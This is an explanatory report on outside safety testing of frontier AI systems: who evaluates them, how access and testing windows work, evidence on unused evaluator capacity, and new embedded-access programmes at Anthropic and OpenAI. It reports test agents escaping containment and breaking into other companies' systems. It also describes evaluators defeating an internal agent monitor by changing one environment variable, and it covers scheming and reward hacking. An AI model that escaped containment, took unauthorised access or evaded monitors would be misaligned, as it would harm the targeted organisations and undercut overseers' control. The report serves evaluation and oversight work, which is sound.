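# Who tests frontier AI systems from outside, and whether more organisations could share the work

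## How a frontier AI system reaches an outside evaluator

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. Developers, the companies that train these systems, include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Before releasing a new system, a developer tests it for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks, and checks how well its safeguards hold. Developers also send some systems to outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, for further tests. A small group of evaluators gets this early access, while university groups and other organisations able to run tests get little or none. People in the field disagree about whether those others could usefully share the work, which depends partly on what evaluators do and how they get access to a system.

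### What an evaluation is

An evaluator typically gives an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, treats an evaluation result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. The "system" includes the trained model, the standing instructions it receives, its settings, the tools it can use, the software that lets it work through many steps (the scaffolding) and the safeguards around it. The result holds only for the set-up that was tested, because changing any of these parts can change the score.

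Two tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, are examples of this. Both come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. One is a capability test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical knowledge of virology. Astra scored 57.8%, the highest result SecureBio had seen, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.) OpenAI switched off its production filters for the capability tests to find out what the model can do if somebody gets round them. The score also excludes questions the model refused to answer, which can make a large difference. In an earlier report, SecureBio noted that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90% of the questions in two of its other biology tests and scored well on the rest.

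The other test, BioTIER, measures safeguards, so it runs with them switched on. SecureBio sends the system a mixture of harmless, borderline and high-risk requests and counts the refusals. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer of the benign requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol. Astra's refusal rate was still below that of the top-performing systems, which refused over 90% of high-risk requests according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, published earlier in the year.

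Neither score can replace the other, because a model with a very high virology score may be safe to sell if its filters work, and unreliable filters may be harmless on a model that can provide little dangerous information.

Both tests examine a model, but an evaluator can also examine whether the company's safety procedures are sound and whether its evidence supports the conclusion that a release is safe. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposed a framework for outside assessors that covers how an organisation designs, develops and deploys a system as well as what the system then does. This work depends heavily on documents and staff, and in an embedded assessment the evaluators work inside the developer. Any plan to share outside evaluation among more organisations has to treat testing models and auditing companies as separate jobs. A virology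 department that can write and grade hard questions has no particular skill at auditing a company's decisions, and an auditing firm may know no virology.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff test a model first, and they can change the tests as they go. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI's staff worried that the model's training data had included some of those flaws, so they built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently.

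Much of the best-known outside evaluation comes from specialist research groups, most of them nonprofits. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. SecureBio covers biology. The head of governance at Transluce, another nonprofit, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that wrote a standard for how outside evaluations should run.

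Commercial firms also test frontier AI systems. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol had solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Vals AI runs benchmarks based on professional work in fields such as law and finance.

Governments have their own teams, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's account of its first year, argues that state evaluators can use national-security information in their tests, which private groups mostly cannot.

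University groups are a less settled case. Kim and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, told NPR that academics can act as evaluators without belonging to an evaluation organisation. The last group is in-house testing teams at organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. They test only whether a system is good enough and safe enough for their own purposes, and they can do so after it is on sale. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators with this kind of adoption in mind.

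### Why a developer brings in outsiders

The industry body for frontier developers lists three purposes in Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

- Confirmation is a check on the developer's own work. The outsider reruns a test, reviews its design, or follows the argument from the results to the claim that the model is safe.
- Robustness means testing the same safety claim by a different method, usually one that the outsider chooses. The Forum gives METR's task suites and Apollo Research's work on scheming as examples.
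- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or capacity that it lacks, for instance during a period of intensive testing.

Only supplementation is directly about workload. Confirmation creates extra work for both sides, because an outsider may need a near-identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, to rerun a test properly. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this is often difficult. Robustness testing also takes substantial time and money. Even under supplementation, the Forum names specialised knowledge, such as a biosecurity expert's, as the most common contribution. The argument that idle teams could speed up testing therefore applies to only part of supplementation. A second opinion from a university group might still be well worth getting, but it would add to the total work in exchange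 for more confidence in a result.

### From near-finished model to release

As training nears its end, a developer has a series of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. The developer's staff alone decide which checkpoints an outsider may see and when. According to NPR, no law requires third-party evaluation.

The developer also picks the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum says developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the developer judges which times and depths those are. Four private firms tried to break through Astra's safeguards before release. OpenAI says such engagements build on longstanding relationships, because returning testers know its policies and can refine their attacks. This is a good reason to use the same firms again, but it is a barrier to organisations that have never worked with the developer.

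Next the two sides agree terms, and here the evaluator has some say. SecureBio publishes what it asks for, which builds on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard:

- versions of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and versions without safety filters or safety training;
- control over the methods, the analysis and its own public report;
- no funding that depends on the results;
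- no training by the developer on any part of its tests.

The developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. It has no authority to strike out unfavourable findings.

An evaluator may not get such terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". This shows most plainly in how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then received only four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

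The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model, commonly through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send requests to the model and collect its answers. SecureBio received a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, a "helpful-only" version that lacks trained refusals of dangerous requests, and two configurations with safeguards in place. Unlike ordinary customers, the four private firms could also see at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attack. UK AISI gives each main AI company and each pre-release exercise its own code name so that staff outside the testing team do not learn what is coming.

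Once the window opens, preparation counts for a great deal. UK AISI designs, reviews and approves its experiments before the model arrives, and drafts the report as well. In its account of its first year it described three tiers of testing:

| Tier | What it involves | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days (one to two weeks with checking and reporting) |
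| Standard | Some manual work, including new attack strategies and limited expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with studies of how much the system helps human users | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. At UK AISI's pace, SecureBio's four business days with Astra were enough to run automated tests but not to check and write them up, let alone follow up an unexpected result. SecureBio still returned results on biological knowledge, multi-step laboratory and design tasks, and refusals, along with a manual assessment, because it already had the tests. A group that had to build its tests after getting access could do very little in four days, however able its people, which affects how much spare capacity there is.

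Once the evaluator reports back, the developer again decides alone what to do. It may fix a weakness, test again, delay the release or go ahead. For Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. The outside evaluators supplied evidence for that decision but had no vote. Some tests also happen after release. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026.

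Finally, the system card may include a summary of the outside results. The developer writes the card and chooses how much detail to include, and the amount varies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several such documents against STREAM, a list of things a reader needs to know about a test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, fully or in part, for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. The best score for any test was 5 of 19 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Opus 4. These scores cover only chemical and biological tests of 2025 models, so they can't be used to judge the cards of 2026. Such gaps in reporting do explain why SecureBio, which wants to keep readers from taking its findings out of context, publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's.

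### How the practice began

The first outside tests of this kind took place in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI brought in outside experts to probe GPT-4, and in the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release.

The leading American developers then signed voluntary commitments at the White House that included external red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. According to Open Philanthropy, 16 companies signed frontier safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and governments set up a network of AI safety institutes there, the forerunner of today's International Network.

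Practice lagged behind. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that METR seemed to have had no special access to any model since those two early tests. He could find one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release, in which Google DeepMind gave UK AISI only a version with its safety training in place. He also argued that red-teaming could not fill the gap, because it gives several experts about 10 hours each with a model, whereas an evaluation team brings tests that took it some 10,000 hours to develop. There is little evidence of the developers' side. Anthropic had said that working with METR took "significant science and engineering support", and one reader of the post relayed a remark from an unnamed employee of a developer that external evaluators were very slow. That remark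 is hearsay, and it concerns quality of service, which more evaluators would not necessarily improve.

Much of the 2024 complaint is now out of date. UK AISI had carried out several pre-release tests by the end of its first year. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. Stein-Perlman had asked developers to share versions of their models without filters or safety training, and OpenAI gave SecureBio such versions of both Sol and Astra. OpenAI's card for Astra names three outside evaluators: SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan (which tests whether hidden instructions in web pages or files can hijack a system). It also mentions the four private firms, but doesn't name them.

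## How concentrated outside testing is, and what is known of unused capacity

OpenAI's system card for Astra names three outside evaluators, but that is one release by one developer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers 75 public system cards for frontier AI systems. The researchers recorded who carried out each evaluation cited in the cards and who funds that evaluator.

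The study mapped 519 evaluations. The developers' own staff did 68% of them, or nearly five per card. The remaining 32% comes to about 166 evaluations, or roughly two per card. The study calls the visible third-party layer thin and finds that it recurs across developers. Some of the evaluators also take money from developers they help to evaluate, which creates a conflict of interest.

Funding for the evaluators is also concentrated. The same few philanthropic, corporate and government funders recur, and the study reports significantly more concentration than chance alone would produce. Some clustering always happens by luck. For example, if 15 funders made 30 grants to evaluators (the numbers are invented) and each grant was equally likely to come from any of them, the average funder would make two grants, but the busiest would usually make four or five. If the busiest had made ten, luck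 would be a poor explanation. A typical test repeats this random allocation many times and checks how often the outcome is at least as lopsided as the real one.

A statistically significant result makes luck an unlikely explanation for the imbalance but doesn't identify the cause. Funders may follow one another's choices, or only a few may care about this kind of work. With enough grants, even a mild imbalance can be significant, so significance doesn't show how large the imbalance is.

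### What the system cards leave out

The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, a limitation stated in the study. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives an idea of how much the map might miss. The institute, a nonprofit that rates developers on safety, used public documents and a company survey to find out who had tested one leading model from each of eight developers before release.

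- OpenAI named nine outside organisations for GPT-5, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, UK AISI and CAISI.
- Anthropic named two for Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI and Apollo Research. Both were also on OpenAI's list.
- Z.ai, a Chinese developer, named a research academy that belongs to China's industry ministry.
- Google DeepMind and xAI reported external tests but did not name the evaluators.
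- For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of external tests.

Google DeepMind and xAI both claim to have had outside testing, but a count of named evaluators would include none of it. The true share of outside evaluations could therefore be higher than 32%, but it could also be lower, because developers may run internal tests that they don't report in their cards.

The finding that the same evaluators recur is easier to confirm. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes a 2026 risk assessment by METR that involved four of the leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists model evaluations from the same year, including those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

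The 68% is a share of the number of evaluations, so an automated benchmark that runs in an afternoon would count as much as a study that occupies experts for several weeks. It also covers only finished tests, so it does not measure how many more an evaluator would have done if a developer had asked.

System cards also miss most of the testing that happens after release. In EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, a public database of benchmark scores, 92% of 134,652 scores come from third parties and 8% from developers, nearly the reverse of the split in system cards. This is because anyone can run a benchmark on a model that is already on sale or free to download without the developer's permission. The number of scores is a poor guide to effort, though, because a single leaderboard can supply thousands with little human work. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes the database, the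 scores come from standard evaluation software, public leaderboards and direct contributions. In June 2026 the database covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but it over-represented English-language tests and the largest models.

Research on social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact has found a similar split. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources, and judged the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Outsiders do a lot of testing, but much of it covers models already available to the public, so it comes too late for the documents published with a release.

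### How much time evaluators get

Evaluators who do get early access complain of too little time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. It also reported that researchers often have to share one rate-limited endpoint with other testers, meaning that the address their software sends requests to accepts only a set number in a given time. Testers who share an endpoint soon reach that limit and can't run large or thorough evaluations before release.

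If shared endpoints are common, they limit how much testing extra evaluators could add. Suppose four teams share an endpoint that accepts 1,000 requests a minute, and all four could use more. A fifth team might ask better questions, but it would cut each team's share from 250 to 200 requests, and total testing would rise only if the developer raised the cap.

Both complaints are testimony, without a count of evaluators or a comparison between years. The testers who described shorter windows are anonymous, and Axios names no source for the shared endpoint. People who are short of time also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who have enough. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, spoke on the record, but about causes. He said companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", and he attributes short windows and limited access to this.

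In published answers to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and xAI said their evaluators had higher limits than ordinary customers but still faced explicit caps, while Z.ai reported no limits. These answers confirm that some evaluators work under caps, but not that they share an endpoint.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is a rough record of the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. The list also omits tests whose duration was not published.

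| Model and release date | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
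| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The testing periods in the table do not shrink steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. Other cases better fit the complaint that testers get less time than before. UK AISI had eight days with one Claude Opus model and three working days with the next, less than three months later. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, including a weekend, and four business days with Astra five months after that. But some testers already had only a few days with the o1 models, so not everyone had the "weeks" that testers remember. All the periods in the table are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers appropriate for most systemic risks.

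The Future of Life Institute also asked developers for the length of the longest continuous access they had given any evaluator. OpenAI reported between two and three weeks, Google DeepMind between three and five, and xAI more than five. Google DeepMind and xAI, which reported the longest access, are also the two that did not name their evaluators, so outsiders can't ask those evaluators to confirm the figures.

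A short testing window can also leave existing capacity unused. Apollo Research, an experienced evaluator, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release, and a second on 26 January. According to miclchen, Apollo expected that the experiments it wanted would take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment of the model. Sending the model to more organisations on the same schedule would not have helped unless one of them had suitable experiments ready.

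### Whether capacity sits idle

Idle capacity means people and tools that could do a useful test but go unused for lack of a system to test, access or money. Measuring it would require knowing how much testing time each group has, how much of it the group uses, and why the rest goes unused. Nobody appears to have published these figures for AI evaluators, surveyed their spare time, or counted the requests for early access that developers have turned down. The claim that capacity sits idle therefore rests on indirect evidence, which is stronger for some groups than for others.

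Developers' own testing teams do most of the reported tests, so they are not idle in the ordinary sense. They may have less work between releases, but no published figures show this.

Among the specialist evaluators, SecureBio is a documented case of a group that wanted to test models but lacked access. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a staff member wrote that SecureBio would like to test models for biological risks before release. The commenter wanted the US government to require developers to allow this, because otherwise each developer could decide. SecureBio has since tested GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra. This is fair but not strong evidence that a capable group can be left waiting for access, because SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025 and some of the people who tested Astra may not have worked there when the comment appeared. METR has the opposite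 problem, as Business Standard reports that it has been struggling to hire enough researchers.

It is harder to judge how much unused capacity university groups have. The public benchmark scores show that many people outside the developers can test released models, and some of them would presumably test an unreleased one if a developer offered it. But a group already busy testing released models would have to drop something to make room for an early test. Switching might well be worthwhile, because a warning before release is more useful than the same warning a month after, but it would not increase the total hours spent on testing.

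There is better evidence that outside testers face barriers than that they have unused capacity. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed the policies, access provisions and enforcement processes of seven major AI companies. It reports that companies can restrict researchers' accounts and that many block certain requests, which hinders people looking for safety problems. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on evaluations, wrote in early 2025 that outside evaluators already faced significant constraints on access and that tighter security would make access harder still. Neither source can establish how many capable teams these barriers keep out, because the existence of a restriction does not show how many groups it blocks.

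Programmes that give universities access seldom report whether anyone uses it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics free or subsidised AI tools, credits or computing power. Seven reported no measure of use or results. Some published the number of awards, but an award may go unused. In eight or nine, depending on how one reads the terms, it was unclear whether a researcher could start the intended work without further permission from the university.

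Lavinda also described her own award at an American university, where a developer had granted her team a workspace with 25 seats. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked for approval, received an automated ticket, and 18 days later had no substantive answer. This is a single case reported by the person affected, and these award programmes support science in general, with no link to pre-release safety tests. But it suggests that slow university approval can leave capacity unused, a problem a developer can't solve by granting more access. Approval might take even longer for a confidential model with its safeguards switched off.

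There are no comparable figures for in-house teams at organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. These teams know their own records and procedures well, so a hospital's team could probably spot a system misreading discharge notes sooner than any specialist evaluator. But the hospital pays them for other work, and we can only guess whether they have spare hours or whether the hospital would lend them out.

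### Willing evaluators and able ones

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) estimated that running evaluations is often only a small fraction of the total effort, and gave 10% as an example. At that ratio, two weeks of testing would require about eighteen weeks of other work. Building a single high-quality set of tests can occupy a small research team full-time for several months. An evaluator can reuse a good set on several models, which spreads that effort, and the ratio may have changed since 2024. Even so, the estimate helps explain why a group without finished tests could do little in a window as short as SecureBio's with Astra.

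Finished tests can also be faulty. Apollo's example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems taken from real projects. Researchers used it widely to compare models before others discovered that a significant number of the problems were unsolvable or lacked the information needed to solve them. To make a corrected version, its developers had to hire many skilled software engineers to check each problem by hand. A group with no record of such checking may wrongly believe its test is ready.

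An organisation that could relieve an established evaluator would need, at the least:

- a working test for the risk in question, with people who can score and interpret the results;
- security arrangements that the developer accepts;
- permission from its own institution;
- staff who are free in the weeks when the model arrives.

Outside groups can meet the first requirement without early access, and some have. Government staff in the UK and the US used LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills, and Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skills, in their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Other groups had built both benchmarks, and the staff also used METR's tasks. Open Philanthropy cites these tests as examples of pre-release work that has used benchmarks it funded. A group can therefore contribute to a pre-release test without access to the model, so counting only the groups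 that receive access understates how many take part. Fully idle capacity would exist only in groups that meet all four requirements and still receive no access. The number of such groups is unknown and may be quite small, because few groups have reason to arrange security and keep staff free for a model that no developer has promised them.

### How a queue can form while teams have time to spare

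Evaluators can be overworked and underused in the same quarter. Suppose two teams test models, and each test takes one team two weeks. Over a 13-week quarter they have 26 team-weeks, enough for 13 tests. If eight models arrive, testing them takes 16 team-weeks, or 62% of capacity. In theory, the teams could test five more.

However, four of the eight models arrive in the same week, and their developers allow two weeks for testing before release. Each team tests one model, and the other two are released untested. If the remaining four arrive well apart, the teams complete six tests in the quarter, using 12 of their 26 team-weeks, or 46%. They still miss a quarter of the models, because their idle weeks fall outside the two weeks when four models need testing at once.

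There is more than one way to clear the queue:

| Arrangement | Models tested | Share of team time in use |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, two-week window | 6 of 8 | 46% |
| Four teams, two-week window | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| Two teams, four-week window for the cluster | 8 of 8 | 62% |

Two further teams would remove the queue, provided that they have clearance and a finished test before the models arrive. If the developers first need a month to agree contracts and security, the extra teams will be too late to test before release. The teams also need the right expertise, since biologists can't take over hacking tests. Keeping teams on standby is expensive. In the example, each extra team does one test, so it works for two weeks out of thirteen. Somebody has to pay for the other eleven, or the team needs other work that it can pause at short notice. University groups might suit this pattern better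 than specialist firms because they have research and teaching to return to, although a lecturer can't easily drop a course mid-term.

A longer testing window would clear the same queue without new teams, but developers would have to delay two of the four releases by a fortnight or hand the models over a fortnight sooner. Some evaluators want to start earlier for another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued in remarks quoted by Axios that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any public release. Testing during training would make evaluators' workload depend less on release dates, though it would probably also mean more tests.

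Such overlaps do occur. According to miclchen, METR received OpenAI's o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September, and had to finish testing both by 9 September. For 2026, METR lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October, and its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 came out during that period. Neither case proves that a test went undone for lack of people. Release dates alone can't prove this either, because two models released in the same week may have reached their evaluators at different times. To find queues, a researcher would need to know when each evaluator received each model and which requests it declined.

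Demand for outside testing is likely to grow. NPR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, and that in late September 2026 executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. If the number of models in the invented quarter rose from eight to twelve, testing them would take up 24 of the two teams' 26 team-weeks, and almost any overlap between testing windows would leave a model untested.

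## The case for a few evaluators with deep access

Recruiting more evaluators might shorten the wait for tests of finished models. But some researchers and companies think the most serious risks arise earlier, while a developer is training a model or using it internally, where outsiders who send requests through an API can't see them. Finding those risks requires access to the company's own systems, records and staff. They argue that developers can give this access to only a few organisations, because it depends on trust, tight security and long familiarity with how the company works.

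### Risks that arise inside the company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it emerged that one of Meta's models had compromised another company in the same kind of test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) connects such incidents to weaknesses in the developers' monitoring and containment. The attacks all happened during testing inside the companies, so giving outsiders longer with the finished models would probably not have prevented them.

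In March 2026, METR found a flaw at Anthropic that no number of evaluators could have found by querying a model through an API, because it was in the software around the model. Anthropic uses AI agents internally and monitors them with software. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of that monitoring system and found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic. The system then became much less likely to check what the agents were doing. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

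A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. Charnock and colleagues doubt that this would work well, because outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, and the developer would have to keep updating it. Evaluators on site can also follow up on what they find. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, were at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, they asked how the company had compiled the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of the agents' transcripts.

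### Why few organisations can get it

Deep access over the internet is dangerous because somebody who stole an evaluator's login details might be able to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), strip out its safety controls or plant a hidden weakness. A developer that hosts evaluators in its own building can issue their laptops, escort them and keep sensitive material in secure rooms, but they also see and overhear things unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that developers vet evaluators, log their activity, limit what they take away and temporarily bar them from joining a competitor.

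All this takes time from the developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff, and much of the work has to be repeated for each new evaluator. Four teams staying three months each need four rounds of vetting and induction, while one team staying a year needs one. A team that already knows the systems and has its contracts in place can also start work sooner after an incident. METR had built such a relationship with Anthropic. METR's website lists a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the attack on the monitoring system, both from March 2026, and a review of the company's claims about automated research followed in May.

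This argument is stronger for the next year or two than as a permanent rule. Charnock and colleagues accept that few organisations are qualified today, but expect demand for embedded work to create more of them. They also want several organisations to take part when one alone lacks the expertise.

### What deep access should involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use information the public can't see to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company and look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

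They insist on auditing the whole company to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which somebody judges the whole from one part. For instance, an auditor might test a model with its safeguards on, find it safe, and conclude that the company has its risks under control, even though the company's staff are using a stronger model with weaker safeguards.

To show how much confidence an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

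- Level 1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 takes in the whole company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. They suggest it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

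The paper also calls for audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a developer changes the model. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write it. All three organisations have since won embedded roles at OpenAI, so they had an interest in the idea, but they also have first-hand experience of what outsiders can't see.

Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators examine, at a minimum, how the developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it puts on them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they behave as the developer intends. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing any further request. The work would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every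 quarter.

Under these terms, the developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and a named senior employee would answer for the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in the worst cases to a government. No developer has promised all of this, but the terms are a useful standard for judging the two programmes that began in autumn 2026.

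### Anthropic's programme

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Its solution is to let outsiders see the unpublished material and publish their conclusions.

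CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Excluding the architecture could matter, because one of Reuters' sources said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

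METR is at the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

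Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

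The first tier is much more restrictive. SecureBio is working under it to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. When SecureBio tests models, it asks for control over its own public report, but under this tier it needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. CNA does not report which tier applies to either, but it says partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage and have more limited rights.

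### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's terms for three of them at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the fourth assessor's task. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds some of the restrictions.

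| Assessor | Question | Access | Duration and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models, including unreleased ones; checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months; two public reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact |
| Goodfire | What do the internal workings of models reveal about faults during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Duration not reported; mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
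| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not reported |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss? | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Not reported |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success, which can teach it to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for a second assessment, of how the company monitors its AI agents.

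Apollo's work has the most detailed public terms. Its team of six will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's intentions and whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour. The team will also examine whether it has happened during internal use and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would create security risks, expose intellectual property or be technically infeasible.

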